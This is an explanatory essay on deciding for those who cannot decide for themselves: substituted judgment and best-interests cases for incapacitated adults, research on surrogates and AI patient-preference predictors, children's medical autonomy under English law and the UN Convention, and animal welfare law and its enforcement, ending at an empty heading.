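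Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to choose what Mr James would have chosen if he had understood his position. The lawyers agreed that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless, and his family did not think it was hopeless yet. So in early December he would probably have accepted all three treatments, including CPR, which had already revived him once. A doctor who thought CPR was cruel would have had to set that opinion aside.

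Under the best interests standard, Mr James's wishes count, but so do the pain and likely result of treatment. Lady Hale, who gave the Supreme Court's judgment, thought the three treatments might need different answers. The drugs had helped him before, and the effect of the kidney machine was hard to predict. But she would probably have ruled out CPR, because it might have left him even more seriously disabled. The two standards therefore lead to the same decision about the drugs but different decisions about CPR.

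Two weeks later he was barely conscious, and efforts to support his breathing and blood pressure clearly distressed him. The best-interests standard now counted against all three treatments. Substituted judgment would have depended on what Mr James had meant by "hopeless", and nobody could ask him. The Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital on 21 December, and he died ten days later.

The court could not have forced the doctors to treat him under either standard. A patient with capacity may refuse a treatment but cannot demand one, and a court deciding for a patient without capacity has no greater power.

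### From a lunatic's estate to life support

Substituted judgment began in a case about money, *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816). Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, considered whether a lunatic named Hinde should support relatives to whom he owed nothing. Eldon reasoned that the court should do what Hinde would probably have done himself, and that Hinde would not have wanted his family to live as beggars. The money came from income Hinde did not need, so a wrong guess would have done him little harm.

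American courts later used the same reasoning to decide whether to keep patients alive. In April 1975, Karen Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods, and afterwards lay in a vegetative state on a respirator. Her father asked to become her guardian, with the power to have the respirator removed. Witnesses recalled that when she talked about other people's terminal illnesses, she said she would not want doctors to prolong her life in that way. The Supreme Court of New Jersey gave these remarks little weight in *In Re Quinlan* (1976) because it considered them "remote and impersonal".

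The judges discounted the only direct evidence of what Quinlan wanted, but let her guardian and family decide whether she would have refused the respirator, provided that her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed she had no reasonable prospect of regaining consciousness. This makes sense if relatives know things about a person that they could never prove in court. In *In Re Grady*, the same court later called it a "disturbing paradox" to preserve someone's personal freedom by letting others make a profoundly personal decision for her. Quinlan's doctors had expected her to die soon without the respirator, but she breathed unaided and lived until 1985.

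Joseph Saikewicz had no past wishes for a court to consider. He was 67, had spent most of his life in Massachusetts institutions and had a mental age of under three. He had leukaemia, which would kill him within weeks or months. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 50% chance of remission, probably for no more than about a year. In 1977 the state's highest court accepted that most people would choose the treatment, but it approved the decision to withhold it from him. Unlike other patients, Saikewicz would not have understood why the drugs made him ill. He would have felt only pain and fear, and staff might have had to tie him down.

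The result seems humane, but the court's explanation is strange. The court asked what Saikewicz would have chosen if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not and never would be. A competent Saikewicz would have lived a different life and might have wanted the drugs. He was hypothetical, like the wiser humanity in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, so the judges had to imagine his choice. They reached a sensible answer by imagining him weighing the real man's suffering, which the best interests standard would have required them to weigh themselves.

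The fiction can also disguise who made a decision. *Matter of McKnight*, another Massachusetts case, describes a 1987 settlement over an institution called BRI that used "aversive procedures", unpleasant treatment meant to stop unwanted behaviour. The settlement covered how to authorise them "by way of substituted judgment". Perhaps some clients would have agreed to them, but once a court has described a punishment as the client's own choice, it becomes harder to ask whether it did him any good.

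Missouri took the opposite approach and required strong evidence of a patient's actual wishes. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. She had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court found this evidence too unreliable. In *Cruzan* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of what the patient wanted.

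Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that a state could later correct a mistaken decision to keep a patient alive, but not a mistaken decision to let her die. He also saw no guarantee that relatives would want what the patient would have wanted. Justice Brennan answered in dissent that nobody can give a patient back the years she spent on life support against her will. Former colleagues of Cruzan then came forward with more recollections, a Missouri judge allowed the tube to be removed, and she died that December. Few people talk about feeding tubes often enough to satisfy such a rule, so treatment continues by default for everyone else, including anyone like Saikewicz.

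### Best interests from the patient's point of view

English law has tried to avoid both the fiction and the demand for proof. The Mental Capacity Act uses a best-interests standard, but requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to consult the people who care for him. The Law Commission, which designed the scheme, wanted it to contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'".

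In the case of David James, two appeal judges had weakened that element. Sir Alan Ward thought Mr James's wishes must give way to his medical interests. Where his wishes were in doubt, Lady Justice Arden would have assumed that he wanted what a reasonable person would want. The UK Supreme Court disagreed with both. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test was "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Recovery could mean returning to a life that Mr James himself would have thought worthwhile, even without good health.

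But she did not think a patient's wishes must always prevail, and on the medical evidence from late December she agreed that the hospital should win. In her simplest example, giving a patient food he dislikes cannot be in his best interests when equally nutritious food is available. If the only food that would keep him alive was one he hated, his dislike would still matter but might not be decisive.

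This seems the better standard, because nobody has to invent wishes for a man like Saikewicz. But the Act gives the patient's wishes no fixed weight. Two judges can agree about what a patient wanted and still reach different decisions, and an unsympathetic judge can disregard the patient's wishes even after considering them carefully.

### How well relatives predict

All of these approaches require someone to work out what the patient would want. The *Quinlan* judges trusted families to do this, and researchers have since tested how well families can do it.

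*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates, the people who would decide for patients, predict what those patients want. In each study, researchers asked patients whether they would want a treatment, such as CPR, in an imagined illness, such as a coma after a stroke. They separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 19,526 paired answers.

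Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no better than next of kin at predicting what the patients would want, and discussing the patients' wishes beforehand did not make the predictions more accurate. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate.

Surrogates are right more often than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in describing them as no more reliable than chance. But guessing that a patient wants what most people want can be more accurate than many relatives. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who answered "no" for all of them would have been right three times in four.

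Patients in these studies were also answering questions about illnesses they did not have. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a husband might remember exactly what his wife once told him and still be wrong about what she wants now. He might also do worse in a real emergency than in a study, because he is frightened and short of sleep.

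Later work suggests that surrogates often confuse the patient's wishes with their own. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates gave judgments that reflected their own wishes for the patient. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Talking in advance may not prevent this. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, describes research in which the only apparent effect of such discussions was that surrogates were less likely to answer that they did not know. This is worrying because a relative who is confident but wrong may be harder to question than one who admits to being unsure.

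### Predicting from data

If a guess based on what most people want is as accurate as a relative's, a computer could make it. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that she would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both scores were higher than 68%, probably because the researchers had to leave out many of the harder scenarios.

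Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their "patient preference predictor" would use large surveys to find how treatment choices vary with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that it would treat a patient according to what other people want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as her emails, health records and answers to questionnaires.

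There is not yet good evidence that a personalised language model can predict what a patient would want. The closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. Its three models, none of them a language model, used progressively more personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalised language model could soon make such predictions.

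Language models have had mixed results at predicting patients' choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients built from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 sample answers from each patient, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of that patient's other answers. With only five samples, accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. A newer model might do better, but artificial patients may also be more consistent than real ones, and so easier to predict.

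*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on people's moral choices about who should receive a kidney. Showing a model 20 of someone's earlier choices hardly helped it predict the rest. A small neural network trained on the same examples predicted 82% correctly when people had to choose, and 76% when they could remain undecided. This suggests that a simpler program might predict people's choices better than a language model. It doesn't refute the proposal by Earp and colleagues, which is to train a model on a person rather than show it a few examples.

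The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, comes from the proposal's own developers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports it without stating how many people took part or what counted as agreement. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design.

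### Counting the mistakes

A single accuracy figure does not show which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose 1,000 patients are in permanent comas and 750 would refuse life support, the same share as in the survey. Relatives are right about 68% of the patients who would refuse and 68% of those who would accept. A population rule predicts that everyone would refuse. An imaginary personalised predictor is right about 80% of each group. Under Missouri's rule, doctors keep everyone alive if no patient has left clear evidence.

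| Who or what decides | Right | Let die against their wishes | Kept alive against their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 680 | 80 | 240 |
| Population rule | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Personalised predictor | 800 | 50 | 150 |
| Missouri's rule | 250 | 0 | 750 |

The population rule makes 70 fewer mistakes than the relatives, but it lets 170 more people die who wanted to live. Anyone who thinks letting such a person die is more than about 1.4 times as bad as keeping someone alive against their wishes should prefer the relatives to the population rule. Only someone who thinks it is more than six times as bad should prefer Missouri's rule to the relatives.

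The personalised predictor makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the relatives do, but only because the example assumes it is right 80% of the time. At the Swiss study's accuracy of 70.6%, it would result in about 74 people dying against their wishes and about 221 being kept alive against theirs, which is hardly an improvement.

### Whether a correct prediction is a decision

Even if a predictor became very accurate, many critics would object that the patient had not decided anything. Judge Meade of New York made this objection decades before anyone proposed using AI, when he refused to follow *Quinlan* and *Saikewicz*. He argued that the right to decline lifesaving treatment is a right to make up one's own mind, and that no one else can exercise it. Starke and Jox make a similar argument about language models, which might name the right treatment without understanding why the patient would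 have wanted it. They think respecting her autonomy means understanding and applying her own reasons, which takes the kind of knowledge people gain by sharing her life.

Earp and colleagues reply that the program should be compared with the relatives who decide now, who often misjudge what the patient would want. Nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who lacks capacity, whether a person or a program made it. They also doubt that understanding is always necessary. If Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. A model could also point to evidence for the family to assess, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live in that state. They want families and doctors to use the prediction alongside what they already know.

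This is a good answer to people who trust relatives but not machines, because a relative's guess is not the patient's decision either. It does not answer Judge Meade's objection, which applies to both. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should make that decision for the patient. Better data can help only with the factual question. Even if a predictor were infallible, someone else would have to act on its prediction, and that person should take responsibility for the decision instead of attributing it to the patient.

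Patients who still have capacity could settle part of this themselves. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in advance whether they prefer a chosen surrogate or a statistical prediction. Some may care more about who decides than about which treatment they receive, and would choose a daughter even if a program were more accurate. Other writers have suggested that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive (written instructions for future treatment), which she could then correct and approve. That would answer Meade's objection for the situations the directive covers, because she would have made up her own mind.

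Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions in best interests decisions as well. This would suit the English approach, in which a patient's probable wishes already count as evidence but don't settle the matter. Even then, a personalised predictor would have little data in a case like Joseph Saikewicz's, because he left no emails or answers to questionnaires. The people deciding for him would have had to watch how he reacted to the needles.

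## Children's rights and the child's voice

A parent's authority over a child shrinks as the child grows up, mostly without anyone going to court, whereas an adult's guardian usually keeps the same authority until a court changes it.

In 1883, English judges upheld a father's right to restrict his seventeen-year-old daughter's contact with her mother, although nobody had alleged anything against the mother's character. Fathers then had almost absolute authority until their children turned 21. In 1969, Lord Denning called that attitude Victorian and described custody as a "dwindling right", which "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

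The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted his description in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Lord Scarman found support for it in William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, a standard eighteenth-century account of English law. A boy in Blackstone's day could take the oath of allegiance at 12 and choose his guardian at 14, years before he came of age. Blackstone called a guardian "only a temporary parent", who had to account to the grown-up ward for everything he had done on the ward's behalf.

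### Mrs Gillick's daughters

In December 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give her four daughters any contraceptive or abortion treatment without her permission. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgment, and in 1982 she sued. Nobody suggested that any of her daughters wanted contraceptives. Gillick lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost three to two in the House of Lords.

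The Court of Appeal had favoured a fixed age of 16, partly because it thought judging each child's understanding of each decision was impractical. Lord Scarman thought a fixed line artificial, because growing up is a continuous process. He held that parents lose the right to decide about a medical treatment once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what is proposed. This test is demanding, because a girl who wanted the pill would have to understand how it worked and also weigh her relationship with her parents, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the risks of having sex at her age.

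Lord Fraser, who also ruled against Mrs Gillick, said a doctor could go ahead without the parents if five things were true:

- the girl understands his advice
- he cannot persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them
- she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception
- her physical or mental health will probably suffer without the advice or treatment
- her best interests require him to act without her parents' consent

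Only the first condition in Fraser's test is about the girl's competence. A doctor who thought a prescription would be bad for her could refuse it even if she understood everything, so Fraser's test gives her less authority than Scarman's does and gives the doctor more.

The two dissenting judges had different reasons. Lord Brandon thought that giving contraception to a girl under 16 was against public policy, even with her parents' agreement, because it made it easier for a man to commit the crime of having sex with her. If a girl threatened to have sex without contraception, he thought the law's only answer should be "Wait till you are 16."

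Lord Templeman accepted that competence depends on the decision. He thought an intelligent fifteen-year-old could consent to having her tonsils out, but that no girl under 16 was competent to decide about contraception. He also argued that a doctor knows only what the girl chooses to tell him, while her parents know her well and might talk her out of it. That is a fair point about most families, but the doctor would already have tried to persuade her to tell them, and a girl who still refused might go without contraception. Templeman rightly noted that neither side had evidence on whether secret prescriptions would lead to fewer pregnancies.

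### Saying yes and saying no

Mrs Gillick's case was about children who wanted treatment. Seven years later the Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when a competent child refuses it.

The girl, known as W in the law reports, had lost her father at five and her mother at eight. Lowe and Juss, in *Medical Treatment*, add that her first foster placement was disastrous and that a foster mother later had surgery for cancer. Her grandfather died when she was nearly 14, and she developed anorexia around that time. At 16 she wanted to stay in her residential unit, but the local authority wanted to move her to a specialist eating disorder hospital. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1992), the trial judge found that she could make an informed decision but authorised the treatment anyway. Her condition worsened during the appeal, and the appeal judges ordered the move before giving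 their reasons.

Under the Family Law Reform Act 1969, a 16-year-old's consent to treatment is as effective as an adult's. Lord Donaldson held that this did not make a 16-year-old's refusal equally effective. In his view, the legal purpose of consent is to protect the doctor from a charge of assault. He compared it to a flak jacket. A doctor needs only one, and can get it from the patient, a parent or the court. Lord Justice Balcombe said judges should have a "strong predilection" to follow the child's wishes, but could override them if refusing treatment would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury.

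Donaldson also observed that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice. This was probably the best reason to treat W, but it is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's finding, and it cannot justify overruling minors whose illness does not affect their minds. The Independent reported that Rachel Hodgkin of the Children's Legal Centre called the judgment "a disaster". Donaldson's reasoning would let a doctor lawfully perform an abortion on an unwilling 16-year-old if her parents consented. He accepted that this was "hair-raising" but trusted medical ethics to prevent it.

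Competent minors decide about their own treatment until a judge thinks the mistake would be too serious. W has some power, because her parents cannot veto a treatment she accepts, but she cannot stop one that a judge thinks she needs. Her understanding does not explain this difference, because she needs the same understanding to say yes as to say no. Refusing may be riskier, since a doctor has already recommended the treatment, and that would be a reason to require more understanding for a refusal. But a judge could still overrule W if she met that higher test.

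Later judges have kept the rule. In 2021 Sir James Munby heard the case of X, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. Everyone agreed she was competent, but according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old*, he held that a court could still override her refusal and that only Parliament could change this. He acknowledged that a competent child's decision is final in some matters, citing a case in which a 13-year-old had the right to decide whether to have an abortion. He also refused to authorise in advance any transfusions X might need over the next two years, so doctors would have to justify each one and she could challenge their evidence.

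University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* calls it a paradox to presume that young people have capacity and then deny them the right to refuse life-saving treatment. The paradox is most obvious just before a patient's eighteenth birthday. In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), Mr Justice Cobb heard from a Jehovah's Witness aged 17 years and 7 months. J wanted an operation on a blocked kidney but would not accept blood even if he bled badly, which his surgeons thought extremely unlikely. The judge found that J was competent and that his views were his own. If the court might allow a transfusion, J planned to have only the safer half of the operation and wait six months for the rest, by which time he would be 18 and nobody could overrule him.

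### What the Convention promises

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) applies similar ideas to every part of a child's life. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, in the wording reprinted by the Saskatchewan Advocate for Children and Youth. The word "a" lets governments weigh other things too. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". The guidance is meant to help the child exercise her own rights, so parents should guide her less as she becomes able to exercise them alone. Article 12 gives any child who can form a view the right to express it freely in all matters affecting her. Adults must give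 her view due weight according to her age and maturity, and must let her be heard in court cases that affect her, directly or through a representative.

Articles 3 and 12 seem to conflict whenever a child wants something bad for her. The committee that monitors the Convention denied this in General Comment No. 12 (2009). It argued that Article 3 sets the goal and Article 12 the method, since adults cannot work out what is best for a child without listening to her. It set no minimum age, told governments to presume that a child can form a view, and asked adults to recognise that children also express views through play, drawing and facial expressions. In General Comment No. 14 (2013), it added that a decision-maker who departs from a child's views should explain why.

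Hearing the child removes much of the conflict, because many bad decisions about children come from not asking them. It does not resolve W's case, because the Convention guarantees a child a hearing but leaves the decision to adults. The judges knew what W wanted, considered it and overruled her, and they could have satisfied both comments by giving reasons.

A child whose government breaks the Convention can complain to the committee if her country has accepted a protocol that came into force in 2014. About fifty countries have accepted it, but the United Kingdom has not. She must normally try every effective remedy in her own country first, and the committee's findings do not legally bind the government. In its first decade the committee registered only a few hundred complaints worldwide, many of them about migration. In 2019 sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained that five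 countries were failing to protect them from climate change. The committee rejected the complaint two years later because they had not first gone to court in those countries. Few children could take a complaint that far without an adult willing to pursue it for years on their behalf.

### How well teenagers decide

In the classic study of children's competence, from 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave four hypothetical treatment dilemmas, about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting, to 96 people, 24 each aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. They scored each person's choice, reasons and understanding. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but usually made similar choices.

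This supports Lord Scarman's view that some children under 16 can decide about treatment. But the participants were healthy, mostly middle-class and of above-average intelligence, and their answers had no real consequences. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) tested the effect of social pressure with a driving game in which players could score more by stopping later at a traffic light but risked a crash. Some played alone and some in front of two friends. Teenagers aged 13 to 16 took many more risks when their friends were watching, while friends made little difference to adults over 24.

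The American Psychological Association told the Supreme Court in one case that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents, and in a later case that they were too immature to face the death penalty. Steinberg and colleagues (2009) defended both positions, which had seemed contradictory. In a study of 935 people aged 10 to 30, they found that reasoning reached roughly adult levels by about 16, but impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept improving for years afterwards. A teenager may therefore decide well with time to think and a doctor to consult, but badly on impulse or under pressure from friends.

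On this evidence, it is odd for the law to treat teenagers' judgment as unreliable in cases like J's. J had months to think, listened to two surgeons and answered a judge's questions. Pressure from a patient's family or religion may still be a concern, but the experiments did not test for it, and adults face it too.

There is less evidence on whether hearing children changes what happens to them. In Australia, Jennifer McIntosh and colleagues (2008) compared two kinds of mediation for separated parents. In one, the mediator discussed the children's needs with the parents. In the other, a specialist also interviewed the children and told the parents what they had said. A year later, the families in the second group had more stable arrangements and had returned to court less often. But the researchers did not assign families at random, and in a small American trial that did, interviewing the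 children made little difference to whether parents reached agreement.

A project in Palm Beach County, Florida, gave foster children their own lawyers. An evaluation by Andrew Zinn and Jack Slowriver (2008) found that these children moved into permanent homes faster than similar children who had no lawyer of their own. Many of the children in the project were too young to instruct a lawyer, so they may have benefited more from having an adult whose job was to keep the case moving than from being heard.

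### The right to an open future

Sir James Munby justified overruling X by saying that the court's aim was to secure her future autonomy as an adult. In W's case, Lord Justice Nolan had similarly said that courts should try to make sure children survive to 18, when they may do as they like with their lives.

Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that children have some rights they cannot use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a spouse. Adults hold these rights in trust for the child and can violate them in advance. A baby cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cuts off her legs has already violated her right to do so later. A guardian must therefore avoid closing off important choices before the child is old enough to make them.

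Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. He worried that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life closes off the others. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had allowed this without asking most of the children what they wanted. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, and she did not want to go to high school.

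The philosopher Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that nobody can keep a child's future open in general. An hour spent practicing the violin can't be spent swimming, and a child who tries a little of everything may never get good enough at anything to have a real option of pursuing it. She also thought that growing up inside a religion gives a child something that a survey of the world's religions cannot. Feinberg had admitted a related difficulty. We would like to raise a child as her adult self would want, but her upbringing helps determine what that adult wants.

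Mills's objection defeats the idea that parents should keep as many options open as possible. It is much weaker against a narrower rule against permanently closing off important options, since someone who took violin lessons as a child can still learn to swim at thirty. Even the narrower rule is hard to apply to J. Death would have ended all his options, but he expected to feel "violated" by a transfusion for the rest of his life, and nobody could have reversed that either.

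### Outgrowing the status

When J turned 18, he gained the right to refuse blood transfusions without having to prove that his judgment had improved. The rule is crude, because it restricts some capable 17-year-olds and frees some immature 18-year-olds. But it also means that no parent or judge can prolong childhood by deciding that a child isn't ready, the way a court can prolong an adult's guardianship. Only children with serious disabilities face a similar risk, since they may pass directly from their parents' authority to a guardian's.

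Parents also know that the child will soon be an adult who can judge how they used their power, stop visiting them or, in Blackstone's scheme, demand the accounts. So they have reason to treat her well even while she can do nothing about their treatment of her.

Every parent, judge and legislator was once a child and knows from experience what it is like to have somebody else decide. Few people know from experience what it is like to have dementia. Having been children probably makes adults more sympathetic to them, but it does not guarantee sympathy, as the father who kept his daughter from her mother in 1883 shows.

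## Animals protected by welfare law

Unlike a child, an animal never becomes able to question how people treated it. Most countries protect animals mainly by punishing people who mistreat them, so an animal, much like a protected historic building, has no legal claim of its own.

### What counts as unnecessary suffering

The UK *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies mainly to England and Wales, makes it a crime to cause a protected animal "unnecessary suffering". It also requires anyone responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs. The Sentencing Council's *Animal Cruelty Annex A* reprints the Act's list of these needs: a suitable environment and diet, the ability to behave normally, housing with or apart from other animals, and protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease. The duty to meet them allows officials to step in before an animal suffers, for instance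 by issuing an improvement notice.

The ban on cruelty protects an animal only from "unnecessary" suffering. To decide whether suffering was unnecessary, a court considers whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether he had a legitimate purpose, whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have done the same. In a textbook chapter on the Act, Rook and Swan give the example of a motorist who hits an animal that runs in front of the car. He commits no offence because he could not reasonably have avoided hitting it.

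The test is harder to apply when someone hurts animals deliberately for profit. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), English judges decided that a farmer had acted cruelly by sawing the horns off his cattle, which made them easier to pack together and raised their price. Lord Coleridge said that the pain must be in proportion to its purpose. But the prosecution's case was stronger because farmers in most of England had already given up dehorning. A painful practice is much easier to call unnecessary when other farmers have shown that they can do without it than when the whole industry relies on it.

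Complying with other legislation or an official code also counts in a defendant's favour. Regulations let English farmers dock piglets' tails and trim hens' beaks under certain conditions, although the Act generally bans mutilation. *One Billion Crimes* (2023), an article on farm animals in the UK Journal of Animal Law, points out that the binding rules on pigs fill 6 pages, while the code of practice fills 54. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, though a court may treat it as evidence of one.

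### Which animals the law leaves out

Britain's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* covers vertebrates "other than those in the wild", according to Defra's explanatory notes. It covers farm animals, including the roughly one billion chickens that British farmers send to slaughter each year. It exempts normal fishing, and UNEP's *Animal welfare Act* notes that a separate 1986 statute regulates most of what happens to animals in laboratories.

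Congress passed the American Animal Welfare Act in 1966 after reports that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The Act originally covered dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and Congress later extended it to other warm-blooded animals and to zoos and circuses. The Department of Agriculture sets minimum standards for housing, feeding and veterinary care. But the Act excludes cold-blooded animals, animals farmed for food or fibre, and rats, mice and birds bred for research. It also bars the department from interfering with the design of experiments, so a scientist may withhold pain relief if the experiment requires it.

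American laboratories report using roughly 800,000 animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act each year. The campaign group Rise for Animals, in *Labs Once Fined Pennies, Now Not Fined At All* (2025), puts the total number of laboratory animals at more than 100 million. In 2021, the veterinarian Larry Carbone reached a similar figure for rats and mice by extrapolating from 16 large institutions, but research organisations objected that his figure was far too high. Even if the true number were a tenth of his, the Act would still not cover more than 90% of laboratory mammals.

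Farming involves far more animals. Americans slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year, and USDA does not apply the federal humane slaughter law to poultry either. State cruelty laws could protect these birds, but many exempt customary farming practices, which lets farmers largely determine what legally counts as cruelty through the practices they commonly use.

### Who enforces the law

In England, councils, the police and private citizens can all prosecute animal cruelty, though a charity, the RSPCA, has long brought most cases. In the United States, the USDA's inspection service, APHIS, enforces the Animal Welfare Act, and private citizens cannot sue a zoo or laboratory for breaking it.

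APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* for fiscal year 2025 record 487 settlements totalling $869,947, an average of about $1,800. APHIS also obtained decisions in 22 formal proceedings, which imposed $257,269 in penalties and suspended or revoked three Animal Welfare Act licences. These totals include penalties under other laws that the agency enforces, so the amount for mistreating animals under this Act must be smaller.

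The agency's power to fine is also in doubt. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (June 2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the accused are entitled to a jury. USDA also uses in-house judges. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* describes an Animal Welfare Institute study of enforcement records from January 2020 to August 2025, which concluded that the ruling had further hindered an already lax agency. According to Courthouse News, the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether *Jarkesy* applies to the Animal Welfare Act, and USDA says it is still assessing its authority. The department defends official warnings as a useful way to encourage compliance.

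Some breeders want the courts to go further. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit filed to stop the USDA’s unconstitutional in-house tribunals* describes a challenge by the Wilsons, animal owners who faced fines of up to $14,575 per violation and denied every allegation. Their complaint is fair, because the judges who hear such cases work for the department that brings them. But if the USDA has to go to an ordinary court for every fine, it will probably seek fewer.

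In February 2026 the government announced a campaign against dog breeders who repeatedly break the rules. Dunlap (2026) reports in *Dog Fighting, Illegal Breeding are Targets of New Federal Enforcement Efforts* that USDA revoked or denied several licences and referred at least one case to the Justice Department. That month government lawyers persuaded a federal court to stop K&M Pets, a Michigan dealer accused of refusing inspections and falsifying records, from doing any business that the Act regulates, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal agencies ordered to prioritize animal welfare enforcement*. A court order like this avoids the *Jarkesy* problem and can do more than a fine, but it helps only animals whose cases the Justice Department decides to take.

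### A zoo visitor, the world's whales and a monkey

People who think USDA is failing animals can sue the department, but to have standing in federal court they must show a concrete injury of their own. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Glickman* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted Marc Jurnove's distress as such an injury. He had repeatedly visited a small zoo on Long Island and seen primates living alone or in unsuitable cages. Inspectors had found the zoo largely compliant, so he argued that the department's standards were too weak. The judges held that he had an aesthetic interest in seeing the animals live in humane conditions, comparable to a hiker's interest in an unspoiled valley.

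The ruling rested on Jurnove's injury rather than the animals', so it does little for an animal that no sympathetic visitor sees. Jurnove eventually lost, because the same court upheld the standards in 2000. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) tried to extend the idea to laboratories. It claimed a constitutional right to hear what research macaques were communicating, and asked for a live video feed. *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails* (Simpson, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, finding no authority for treating the monkeys' sounds as protected speech.

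Other lawyers have sued in the name of the animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer representing all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises challenged the U.S. Navy's use of sonar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found nothing in the Constitution that stops Congress from letting animals sue, but held that Congress had not done so in any of the statutes the lawyer cited. The judges accepted that animals have many legal rights, so on their account a whale has rights that it cannot enforce in court, even through a lawyer.

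*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) showed why courts worry about who represents an animal. Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, had apparently photographed himself with David Slater's camera, and PETA sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright. The Ninth Circuit followed its whale decision and held that the Copyright Act did not allow animals to sue. It also rejected PETA as Naruto's next friend, because PETA had no significant relationship with him and no law authorised next friends for animals. PETA had by then settled with Slater and tried to drop the appeal, although Naruto was not a party to the settlement and, unlike a child with a next friend, could not grow up to complain about it. The judges remarked that PETA seemed to be using him as an "unwitting pawn".

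### Happy the elephant

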